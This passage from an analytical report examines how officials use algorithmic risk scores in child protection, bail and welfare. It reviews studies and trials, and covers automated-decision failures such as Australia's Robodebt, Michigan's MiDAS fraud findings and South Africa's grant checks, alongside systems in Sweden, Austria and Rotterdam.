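The evidence for officials' judgement is better in child protection, where much of the early research concerned Allegheny County's screening tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works. When someone reports a concern about a child, state staff first decide whether the report alleges abuse or neglect. The county must investigate every allegation of abuse, so the tool isn't used for those reports. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a screener decides whether to send an investigator.

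The screener reads the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool. The tool uses county records, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail, to estimate the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. It does not use race. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

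The rules for using the score have changed over the years. In the version Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number if the score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the screener sees a recommendation not to investigate, which they can reject without approval. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides without a recommendation. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

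The county wants to know whether a child is in danger, and removal from home is only a proxy for that. The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its human services department explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). For example, a hostile neighbour can report a child again even if the danger to the child hasn't changed.

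### Wrong scores and racial gaps

Soon after the county introduced the tool in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. The fault gave researchers an unplanned test of the tool's users. In a 2020 conference paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. They extended the analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova 2022).

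After the county introduced the tool, screeners' decisions moved closer to its scores, but screeners were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. In particular, they still tended to investigate when the score was too low. They deferred to the score slightly too much when they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The screeners could do this without noticing the fault, because they had heard the allegation and could read the records themselves, and these often pointed to the same risk as the correct score. A reviewer who saw only the score would have had no protection against the error. The test was also fairly easy, because many of the errors were small. The measure of success was agreement with the correct score, which can itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

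In 2022, Cheng and colleagues used a different measure, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng's team estimated the gap would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, but it was 9% with the screeners' decisions. Fogliato and colleagues also found a smaller gap than the algorithm alone would have produced, but they found no change from the years before the county used the tool.

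Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared almost 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among the reports with the highest scores, which the county investigates by default.

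These findings are compatible. Screeners seem to have reduced a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. In the high-risk cases, the county's default seems to have reduced a racial gap that screeners were producing, because it made it harder for them to depart from the algorithm.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether the county had narrowed the gap by leaving more children in danger. They counted reports that the county did not investigate and after which a child entered foster care within six months. The rate of these missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The rate of investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both. Two of the three researchers lead a wider research programme on such tools, and other changes in the county could explain part of the before-and-after differences. But investigations of alleged abuse,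 where the tool had no role, did not show the same improvement.

Staff can still differ greatly when they see the same score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* shows that senior workers at one child abuse hotline were far more likely than their junior colleagues to send a report for investigation, even after researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case.

### How caseworkers talk about a score

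Records of decisions do not show why staff depart from a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county let randomly chosen teams see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter care within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

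Teams accepted scores that matched their view, usually explained away scores that contradicted it, and largely ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. In both, the team had planned not to open an investigation but became more cautious after seeing the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

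Some of the explanations were sound. The tool did not use the report the team was discussing, so it could not account for a new injury. In other cases the family was already seeing a social worker. But one caseworker said a score was low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

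The transcripts show that the scores had little influence on decisions, but they don't show whether the decisions were right. A team that left a child with a score of 19 at home may have assessed the family more accurately than the tool did, or may have missed a real danger. The recordings also come from only one county, soon after it introduced the tool.

### Trials that followed the children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county, covering 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Teams could see the score for randomly chosen families but not for others. The researchers then used hospital records to look for injuries and other signs of harm to the children.

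Children in families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The corresponding figure for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was just under 5%, which is slightly stronger evidence, but the researchers had specified only the six parts in advance, not the index. The trial is good evidence that the tool helped, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

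The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the improvement did not come from obeying the tool. But the children they decided not to investigate went on to show fewer signs of harm than the equivalent children in the comparison group, so the teams seem to have become better at recognising which families did not need a visit. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, leaving staff more time to consider what was new. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases.

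In both Colorado counties, therefore, the decision to investigate had little to do with the score, but in one of them using the score seems to have protected children. A researcher who measured only agreement between decisions and scores would have concluded that both tools were useless. Timing may explain the difference. Douglas County's teams looked at the score after forming a view, whereas the teams in the trial looked at it before they deliberated. Having reviewers record their own judgement first, as proposed in the previous section, makes a program's influence easier to measure, but it may also give reviewers a position to defend.

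The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test the algorithm without staff. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have protected children less well, and treated groups less equally, than staff and the algorithm together.

A later trial found a more direct effect. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual records. Children with the highest scores received more services and entered foster care more often, and the number of later maltreatment reports fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Later reports measure harm less directly than injuries do, because they depend on a teacher or neighbour noticing something and deciding to call.

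These results may not be typical. Eiermann (2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties and found that adopting such tools did not make later confirmed maltreatment less likely. The effects varied between counties. The study covered many more places than the trials did, but it could not randomise which counties adopted a tool, so the trials are better evidence about the tools they tested.

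### Trusting the machine, or trusting a stereotype

Much of the worry about human oversight comes from research on pilots and doctors, who sometimes miss a problem because an automated system did not flag it, or act on a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for this tendency, called automation bias, in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it, and measured how often participants followed the prediction.

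In two groups of citizens (605 and 904 people) and among 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than an expert's. This does not show that people trust algorithms the right amount, because people who defer too readily to all advice would produce the same result.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In the second experiment, citizens followed a prediction more often if it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not. They took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest this had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. Kentucky's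 judges, who were making real decisions, did treat Black and white defendants differently when they overrode recommendations.

More recent evidence from real decisions also gives little sign of automatic deference. Lee and colleagues built two models to score applicants to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when officers saw the more favourable of their two scores.

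This is reassuring for an applicant who happened to get the lower score, but officers who are not influenced by arbitrary differences between scores may also ignore useful ones. Lee and colleagues did not try to measure whether the officers chose the right applicants, because there is no agreed standard for who should be admitted.

People may also fail to intervene when it matters most. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues cite, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations than its others.

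### Reviews that pool many experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of many experiments on people working with AI. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. This agrees with the older review of 53 articles described in the previous section.

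The reviews use the demanding standard that Office B failed, even though its officials did better with the program than without it. Their findings are good reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer will improve an accurate program, but much weaker reason to take a program away from an official who must make the decision anyway.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The table leaves out studies that measured only whether officials followed the algorithm.

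| Study | Measure of success | Officials with the algorithm compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Misconduct by released defendants | Algorithm alone | 90% of judges did worse |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Public safety | Judges without scores | Expected gain did not appear |
| Cheng and colleagues | Racial gap in investigations | Algorithm alone | Smaller gap |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Racial gap, missed cases | Staff before the tool | Both fell |
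| Grimon and Mills | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Staff without scores | Fewer signs of harm |
| Baron and colleagues | Later maltreatment reports | Supervisors without scores | Fewer reports |

The bail study and the Colorado trial do not contradict each other, because an official using an algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone but better than an official without one. But Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool alone would have. Most bail judges did not outperform their algorithm, so the type of decision must matter too.

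One reason is the information that only the official has. A child protection team knows what the caller has just said about the child, which is often the most important fact in the case. The Colorado tools did not have this information. The bail algorithm already used the defendant's record and the type of charge, so the judge's additional information was less valuable, and most judges misused it. The child protection team's advantage may shrink as agencies adopt language models, which can read the caller's account, unlike the tools in these studies.

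The value of a departure also depends on whether the algorithm predicts what the official needs to know. Under bail law, judges must assess the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm estimates. A child protection team has to decide whether a visit would help, which is a different question from whether a court is likely to remove the child. Suppose a team has time to visit only one of two families. The first child has a 30% chance of serious harm without a visit and 28% with one, because a social worker already sees the family every week. A visit would reduce the second child's chance from 15% to 5%. A tool that ranks children by risk puts the first child at the top, but visiting the second prevents five times as much harm. A researcher who checked only whether high-scoring children later came to harm would wrongly count the decision to visit the second child as a mistake.

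Grimon and Mills think their teams reasoned roughly this way. 30% of the children with the highest score had an investigation in the previous year.

Incentives can lead officials to follow or depart from an algorithm regardless of what they know about the case. A caseworker who leaves a high-scoring child at home will find it hard to explain if the child is later hurt, while an unnecessary visit rarely makes the news. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". This may be why both of the decisions that changed there became more cautious. In Kentucky the recommendation had the opposite effect, because it gave judges who released people some protection.

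Workload affects whether officials can use what they know. Bail judges decide within minutes, usually alone. The teams in the Colorado trial had about five members, who divided up the record searches and had to agree on a decision. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure and less when they had to account for their decisions. A tool that saves a team from reading 20 old reports may improve the team's judgement, but could worsen it if managers then give the team twice as many cases.

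Designers can also take account of where people need help. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment where participants made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with advice from different algorithms. The designers of the most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure, so they chose its recommendations to help in those cases rather than simply to identify the best applicants. People who used it did better than people without advice and any of the algorithms alone. An agency that wanted to copy this would first have to find out which decisions its own staff get wrong, which is much harder for a test such as "good reason for delay" than for a hiring game with known answers.

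## How public bodies have justified automated decisions

The judges and caseworkers in those studies could disregard the algorithm. Public bodies that have let software decide by itself have often put more weight on the number of cases, which their staff could not get through, than on consistency. Courts, auditors and inquiries have since examined several of these systems, and some of the failures they found had little to do with the lack of an official making the decision. Staff who must apply an unlawful rule or rely on bad data will work more slowly than a computer but make the same mistakes.

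### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid unemployment and other benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on them. The department also received annual earnings from the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year between the two sets of records. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that, because of the cost, staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. In early 2015 the department proposed an online system that would let it pursue all of them, going back to the financial year 2010–11. It later estimated that it would contact people about 783,000 discrepancies in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as staff had been investigating each year.

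Much of the saving came from inquiries the department would stop making. Under the old procedure, an officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. Under the new system, recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

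Ministers approved the plan in March 2015 as part of a budget measure called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". The proposal they saw did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which the advocacy group Self Employed Australia selected from the report of a later public inquiry. The department responsible for social security policy had already advised that using averages in this way was unlawful.

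The system, which became known as Robodebt, sent each person a letter about the discrepancy and gave them 21 days to go online and confirm or correct their earnings. If they did not reply, left gaps, or accepted the annual figure, the computer divided each employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the job. If the person had been overpaid according to this average, the computer calculated a debt and sent a demand. It also added a 10% recovery fee unless the person reported a personal reason for getting their earnings wrong. Private debt collectors pursued people who did not pay.

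Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and spends the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting zero earnings every fortnight. His employer has told the tax office that he worked there all year, so the computer divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
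| What the system assumed per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, and the fee would raise the demand to A$6,435, even though he owes nothing.

Glenn describes a very similar case, that of a woman he calls Ms H. She had left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits, but the tax office's record showed her working there for the whole financial year. The system calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. When she asked for a reassessment, an officer also wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

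People with irregular work could be sent debts even when their dates were correct. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no shifts. He confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, and received a demand for A$3,777.43. The department later reduced this debt to zero too.

### What the inquiries found

The department defended the system by pointing out that about 20% of the people it contacted owed nothing, much the same share as under the old procedure. Glenn agreed that this was not an error rate, since it is reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy. He was also satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time of each decision. But the demand for A$6,435 would also count as accurate by that standard, because the arithmetic is correct once the average is accepted. The department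 told him that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and he suggested testing a sizeable sample. The department had paused the system in January 2017, and it resumed after his report.

It might not have done so if officials had been candid with him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people of corruption. Green prefers oversight of institutions to review of each case, but such oversight also relies on the institution to disclose what it knows.

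The government's chief legal adviser said in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and two months later the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. In a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for such debts. It had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to withdraw the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. The court called the affair "a massive failure of public administration". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed that they owed money.

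### Whether officials would have stopped it

Staff ran an earlier version of Robodebt for a year before the online launch, handling 100,000 discrepancies under an interim process. If someone did not reply, or replied incompletely, an officer averaged the person's annual earnings and calculated the debt by hand. A reviewer following those instructions would have sent the man in the example the same demand.

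The interim process's one advantage was that everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen and enter the right figures. An officer might have told Mr S that his annual total was not the figure that mattered. People using the online system had to work this out from a letter that, until January 2017, did not give the compliance team's telephone number. So a bad rule was already in place when the officers were removed, and removing them made it worse.

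Some of the remaining staff could do little about errors they noticed. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or employer had already provided. An officer in that position might legally count as human involvement without providing a meaningful check.

The old procedure had also limited the damage because it was slow. At 20,000 cases a year, staff would have needed about 39 years to handle the 783,000 cases that the department planned to handle in one year. The work required for a proper inquiry protected people more than the presence of an official did, since the same department handled 100,000 cases in a year once its staff could skip the inquiries.

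According to the inquiry, the results of the department's 2015 pilot suggested that about 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averages. The department's report on the pilot recorded that appeals were below the normal rate. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and the system was doing well on both.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how automated decisions work, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend simply putting an official back into every decision. Publishing the rules would have been a good remedy for this failure, because a welfare lawyer could have spotted the income averaging without seeing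 any individual cases.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged people's earnings, but used the result to accuse them of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. According to Government Technology, some of the claims it examined dated back to 2007.

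In its statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it wanted to "remain vigilant against fraud, which hurts both residents and employers". That is a good reason to look for fraud, but it does not explain why a computer should decide who has committed it. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, which a record of wages cannot establish.

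The agency took each person's total wages for a quarter and spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in January and the first half of February, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have worked throughout March and hidden it. State law set penalties of up to 400%, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a demand for $5,000. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

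The agency later reviewed its fraud findings, so readers can compare those the computer made alone with those in which staff had some part. The figures for the computer-only findings come from a union newspaper's report, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The figures for findings involving staff come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when the agency was about halfway through some 28,000 cases.

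| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Findings that involved staff were about half as likely to be wrong, if a reversal counts as an error. But the agency had not assigned cases at random, so staff may have received the ones with better evidence. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a few keystrokes to a real investigation. And a reversal does not prove that the person was honest, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not cooperate.

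Even so, 47.5% is a very poor result for fraud accusations that people had helped to make. The table lists the agency's reasons for these reversals, which help explain the figure. The case numbers are calculated from the agency's percentages, and the last column is a judgement about each reason.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases | Could a reviewer have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | About 4,950 | Only by refusing to follow the agency's practice |
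| New information after contacting the claimant | 15% | About 1,030 | Often, by contacting the claimant earlier |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | About 515 | Only by waiting or reopening the case |
| No overpayment | 5% | About 340 | Yes, by checking the amount |
| Returned by the state's hearing body | 0.5% | About 35 | Unclear |

Most of the reversals therefore came from averaging, which both the staff and the computer used and which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. If the cases reversed for averaging are left out, the agency reversed about 20% of the remaining findings (1,924 of 9,506). A careful person could have caught many of those errors, especially by telephoning the claimant before accusing her of fraud.

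The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and that a new state law required human verification. The ban on averaging wages probably mattered at least as much, because staff who verified every finding but kept averaging would have repeated the largest group of errors in the table.

Penalty revenue may have made the errors seem less urgent to the agency. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association, which cited the state legislature's fiscal office. Not all of that money came from MiDAS, but an agency that counts penalties as a sign of successful enforcement will be slow to ask why it is collecting so many. The Michigan agency later agreed to refund $20.8 million.

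### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, most of the people who lost money had not been accused of anything. In May 2020 the country's social security agency introduced a grant called Social Relief of Distress for people with almost no other support. It is now worth R370 a month, about US$23.

Under regulations passed in April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their bank accounts and government databases, and refused anyone who appeared to have an income above R624 a month. In many cases the regulations treated the software's decision as final, and people who wanted to appeal also had to do so online. Automation was meant to streamline the grant's administration, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). That account comes from lawyers for an organisation that has joined the court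 case to warn about the risks of such systems.

The bank check treated a deposit as a sign of income. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar who works for the same organisation, points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit may be a loan, or money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose a woman's brother has no bank account, so he has R700 paid into hers and she gives it to him in cash. The software counts the R700 as her income and refuses the grant. An official would also refuse it if required to count every deposit as income, but not if allowed to ask about the R700 and disregard it.

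A reviewer could have helped here, but only if they had the authority to look beyond the bank record. Changing the test would help more people, for example by ignoring single deposits or asking applicants about them before refusing an application. Neither a reviewer nor a better test would help people who could not apply because they had no internet connection, so the online-only rule was a separate problem.

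Gaffley reports that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at first to 5.6 million by 2022, and he blames the new application process. The numbers alone don't show how many people the software wrongly refused, since some may have found work or given up applying. But the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, so most of those who no longer received the grant probably still needed it. The government also cut the grant's budget by billions of rands.

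On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the two groups that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. It declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks, and found that the system had unfairly excluded eligible people. Gaffley interprets the judgment to mean that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the state must monitor whether they respect constitutional rights. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

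### Routine decisions in Sweden

Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, mostly without scandal. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of them, or 82%, without human involvement, and none used AI. The auditors looked closely at three: parental benefit, annual income tax for individuals, and learner's permits for drivers.

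The online forms check what people enter, and the agency's computers run further checks. Case officers handle selected cases, such as those with a high risk of fraud or error. The auditors found that people got decisions faster and that the cost of administering all three had fallen, though they could establish that automation was the cause only for parental benefit. Treatment had also become more equal, because every case went through the same automatic checks and the agencies used the same criteria to choose cases for manual handling.

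These decisions suit a computer partly because the data measure what the decision depends on. Income tax depends on a person's income over the year, so the Swedish Tax Agency needs an annual total. Robodebt used the same kind of figure to estimate income in individual fortnights, which an annual total does not show.

The auditors were much less satisfied with how the agencies looked for mistakes. Manual checks of high-risk cases were inadequate, officers did not always treat equivalent cases alike, and the agencies did far too little to find out whether fully automated decisions were correct. Some decisions lacked clear documentation, and it was not always clear who was responsible for them. The auditors told all three agencies to follow up their automated decisions, but did not ask for an official to be involved in every case. They also suggested that the Transport Agency consider automating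 more of its work on learner's permits.

Sweden's record is therefore good on speed, cost and equal treatment, but incomplete on accuracy. An agency that rarely checks its automated decisions might not notice an error in the code for years.

### Social assistance in Trelleborg

The southern Swedish city of Trelleborg has applied automation to the more contentious decision of whether someone qualifies for social assistance, the last public safety net. In slides, Schlyter (2018), who worked for the city, presented automation as part of a shift in focus from people's right to support towards self-sufficiency. The software gathers information and calculates the payment, and applicants can expect a "decision tomorrow".

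In its submission to the OECD, the city says that automation would leave staff more time to help people into work. It also reports that the time to handle a case fell from ten days to one. For someone who cannot buy food, that is a large benefit, and a slower human decision would have to be considerably better to justify the wait.

The city also cut the number of caseworkers from 11 to 3, according to the Eticas Foundation. This cut is hard to reconcile with the promise of more time for clients, unless the other eight moved to jobs where they still helped the same people. The foundation adds that the city did not tell applicants about the automation. Applicants who do not know that software decided their claims will have trouble working out what the software might have missed.

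AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that many social workers objected because a professional has to assess each person's need. Most other towns have been more cautious. In the survey that AlgorithmWatch cites, 8% of municipalities used some automation in this work, but only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. Ranerup et al.'s *Digital Discretion*, a study of Swedish social services, found that automation had a positive effect on how civil servants used their discretion, mainly in ethical, democratic and professional terms. It left the question of whether automation influences fair and uniform decisions to later research.

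Trelleborg has also reported that far fewer people have received social assistance since it introduced the system. The city has achieved its aim if these people found jobs, but the drop is a sign of failure if they gave up because nobody helped them with the form. To find out, the city could follow up people who left or were refused assistance, and have social workers audit a random sample of the refusals.

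## How public bodies have justified keeping a person in the decision

Swedish towns other than Trelleborg that automated part of their social assistance work still left the decision to a person. Public bodies in other countries have often done the same when using contentious tools. They tend to defend these tools by claiming both that they are more objective or accurate than people's unaided judgement and that staff make the decision anyway.

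Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a DWP spokesperson who praised the model's accuracy and then said that people always decide. Rotterdam makes both claims in a single sentence about Avola, a program that advises caseworkers on whether someone qualifies for social assistance. The sentence appears in *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms. Green collected similar statements from American agencies.

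| Public body | Date and audience | Claim for the tool | Claim for the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey courts | 2017, court publication | An "evidence-based" practice | The score does "not replace judicial discretion" |
| Allegheny County | 2019, replies to concerns about the tool | "Few, if any, unintended adverse effects" | Supervisors have "full discretion" |
| Austrian employment service | Before a launch planned for 2021, public debate | Objective and precise | The score is a second opinion |
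| Rotterdam | July 2024, public register | An objective set of data | The employee ultimately decides |
| DWP | April 2026, a journalist | "Three times better at identifying fraud risk" | "Real people always make the final call" |

Green argues that assurances like those in the last column create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools.

### When both claims are true

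The agencies can reasonably reply that a tool can be better than staff on average and still need exceptions. In the earlier example of three offices, Office A's program decided 90% of claims correctly, and its officials' overrides raised that to 91%. If the officials alone would have decided only 80% correctly, the office was right to use both.

But the same two claims would be true of Office B, whose overrides reduced accuracy to 87%, and of Office C, whose officials made the final decision but never overrode the program.

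An agency that wanted to show it resembles Office A would have to publish how well staff do without the tool, how well the tool does alone, and how often staff are right when they depart from its advice. Figures on staff time and training would help explain the results.

### Austria's second opinion

Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a model that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as their age, sex, education, health and work history. People went into the high group if they had an estimated chance of more than 66% of working for three months out of the next seven. They went into the low group if they had an estimated chance of less than 25% of working for six months out of the next two years. The AMS meant to concentrate expensive help, such as training courses, on everyone in between.

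In a version of the model that the AMS published, being a woman lowered the estimate, and caring responsibilities lowered it further for women but not for men. The AMS replied that the model described the labour market as it was. This reply supports the claim of precision, because discrimination by employers does reduce women's chances of finding work.

But a counsellor has to decide whether a course would help, and, as with child protection visits, a forecast does not show this. A woman in the low group might gain more from retraining than a man in the middle group. So even if her score was accurate, she could still need a counsellor's judgement, as long as counsellors did move people like her out of the low group.

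The litigation was largely about whether counsellors would in fact make the decisions. Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020. That December, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS, accepting that they would. Three years later, the country's highest administrative court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. By then the EU's Court of Justice had decided the SCHUFA case, which meant that a score could itself count as an automated decision if counsellors relied heavily on it. The lower court therefore had to examine how much they would rely on the score, however the AMS described it.

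### Discretion in Allegheny County and New Jersey

Allegheny County attributed its tool's lack of adverse effects to "workers' willingness to use their own discretion". That willingness is not enough, because workers can override a score even when it is right. The county also gave an assurance of "full discretion", but only for supervisors. Under its later rules, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave most high-scoring families uninvestigated.

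Still, Allegheny's defence has more evidence behind it than the others in the table. The year after these statements, De-Arteaga and her colleagues reported that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The test may have been easy, but it did examine whether staff could do what the county said they did.

In 2017, the New Jersey courts adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. Its developer, Arnold Ventures, stressed that judges are "not required" to follow it. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that, in practice, judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which has increased the number of people in jail.

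This makes the second claim true but weakens the first. If a score is valuable because it rests on evidence, overriding it loses some of that value unless the judge knows something important that the score leaves out. Most of the bail judges Angelova and her colleagues studied apparently had no such knowledge. New Jersey nearly abolished money bail when it introduced the score, so changes in jail numbers or missed court dates after 2017 cannot show how well judges used the score. Showing judges the score only in randomly chosen cases would provide better evidence.

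In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), Indiana's Supreme Court allowed risk scores in sentencing and relied even more heavily on discretion, trusting trial judges to give the tools "proper consideration and appropriate weight". But a judge who has not seen how often a score is wrong for similar defendants has no good way to decide how much weight to give it.

### Avola and the caseworker's final say

Avola applies coded rules from the Dutch social assistance law to facts about the applicant and makes no predictions. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022. For each application, the caseworker receives a report showing whether the person qualifies, how the program applied the law, and which facts decided the result. The caseworker can check each step, which is much harder with a risk score.

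Here the two claims fit together well, because Avola applies the same rules to everyone and the caseworker makes sure the facts are right. But Rotterdam also states that incorrect information is the only possible cause of wrong advice, and that wrong advice may lead the caseworker to refuse benefits by mistake. The city therefore accepts that the caseworker's check can fail in the only situation where it expects Avola to be wrong.

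Besides incorrect information, errors can come from programmers misreading a law, as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did with travel expenses. Rotterdam states that it checks the rules systematically and accepts no errors in them, but gives no results from these checks. According to its entry, caseworkers may depart from the advice, but the entry has no figures on how often they do so, how much time they have or what training they get.

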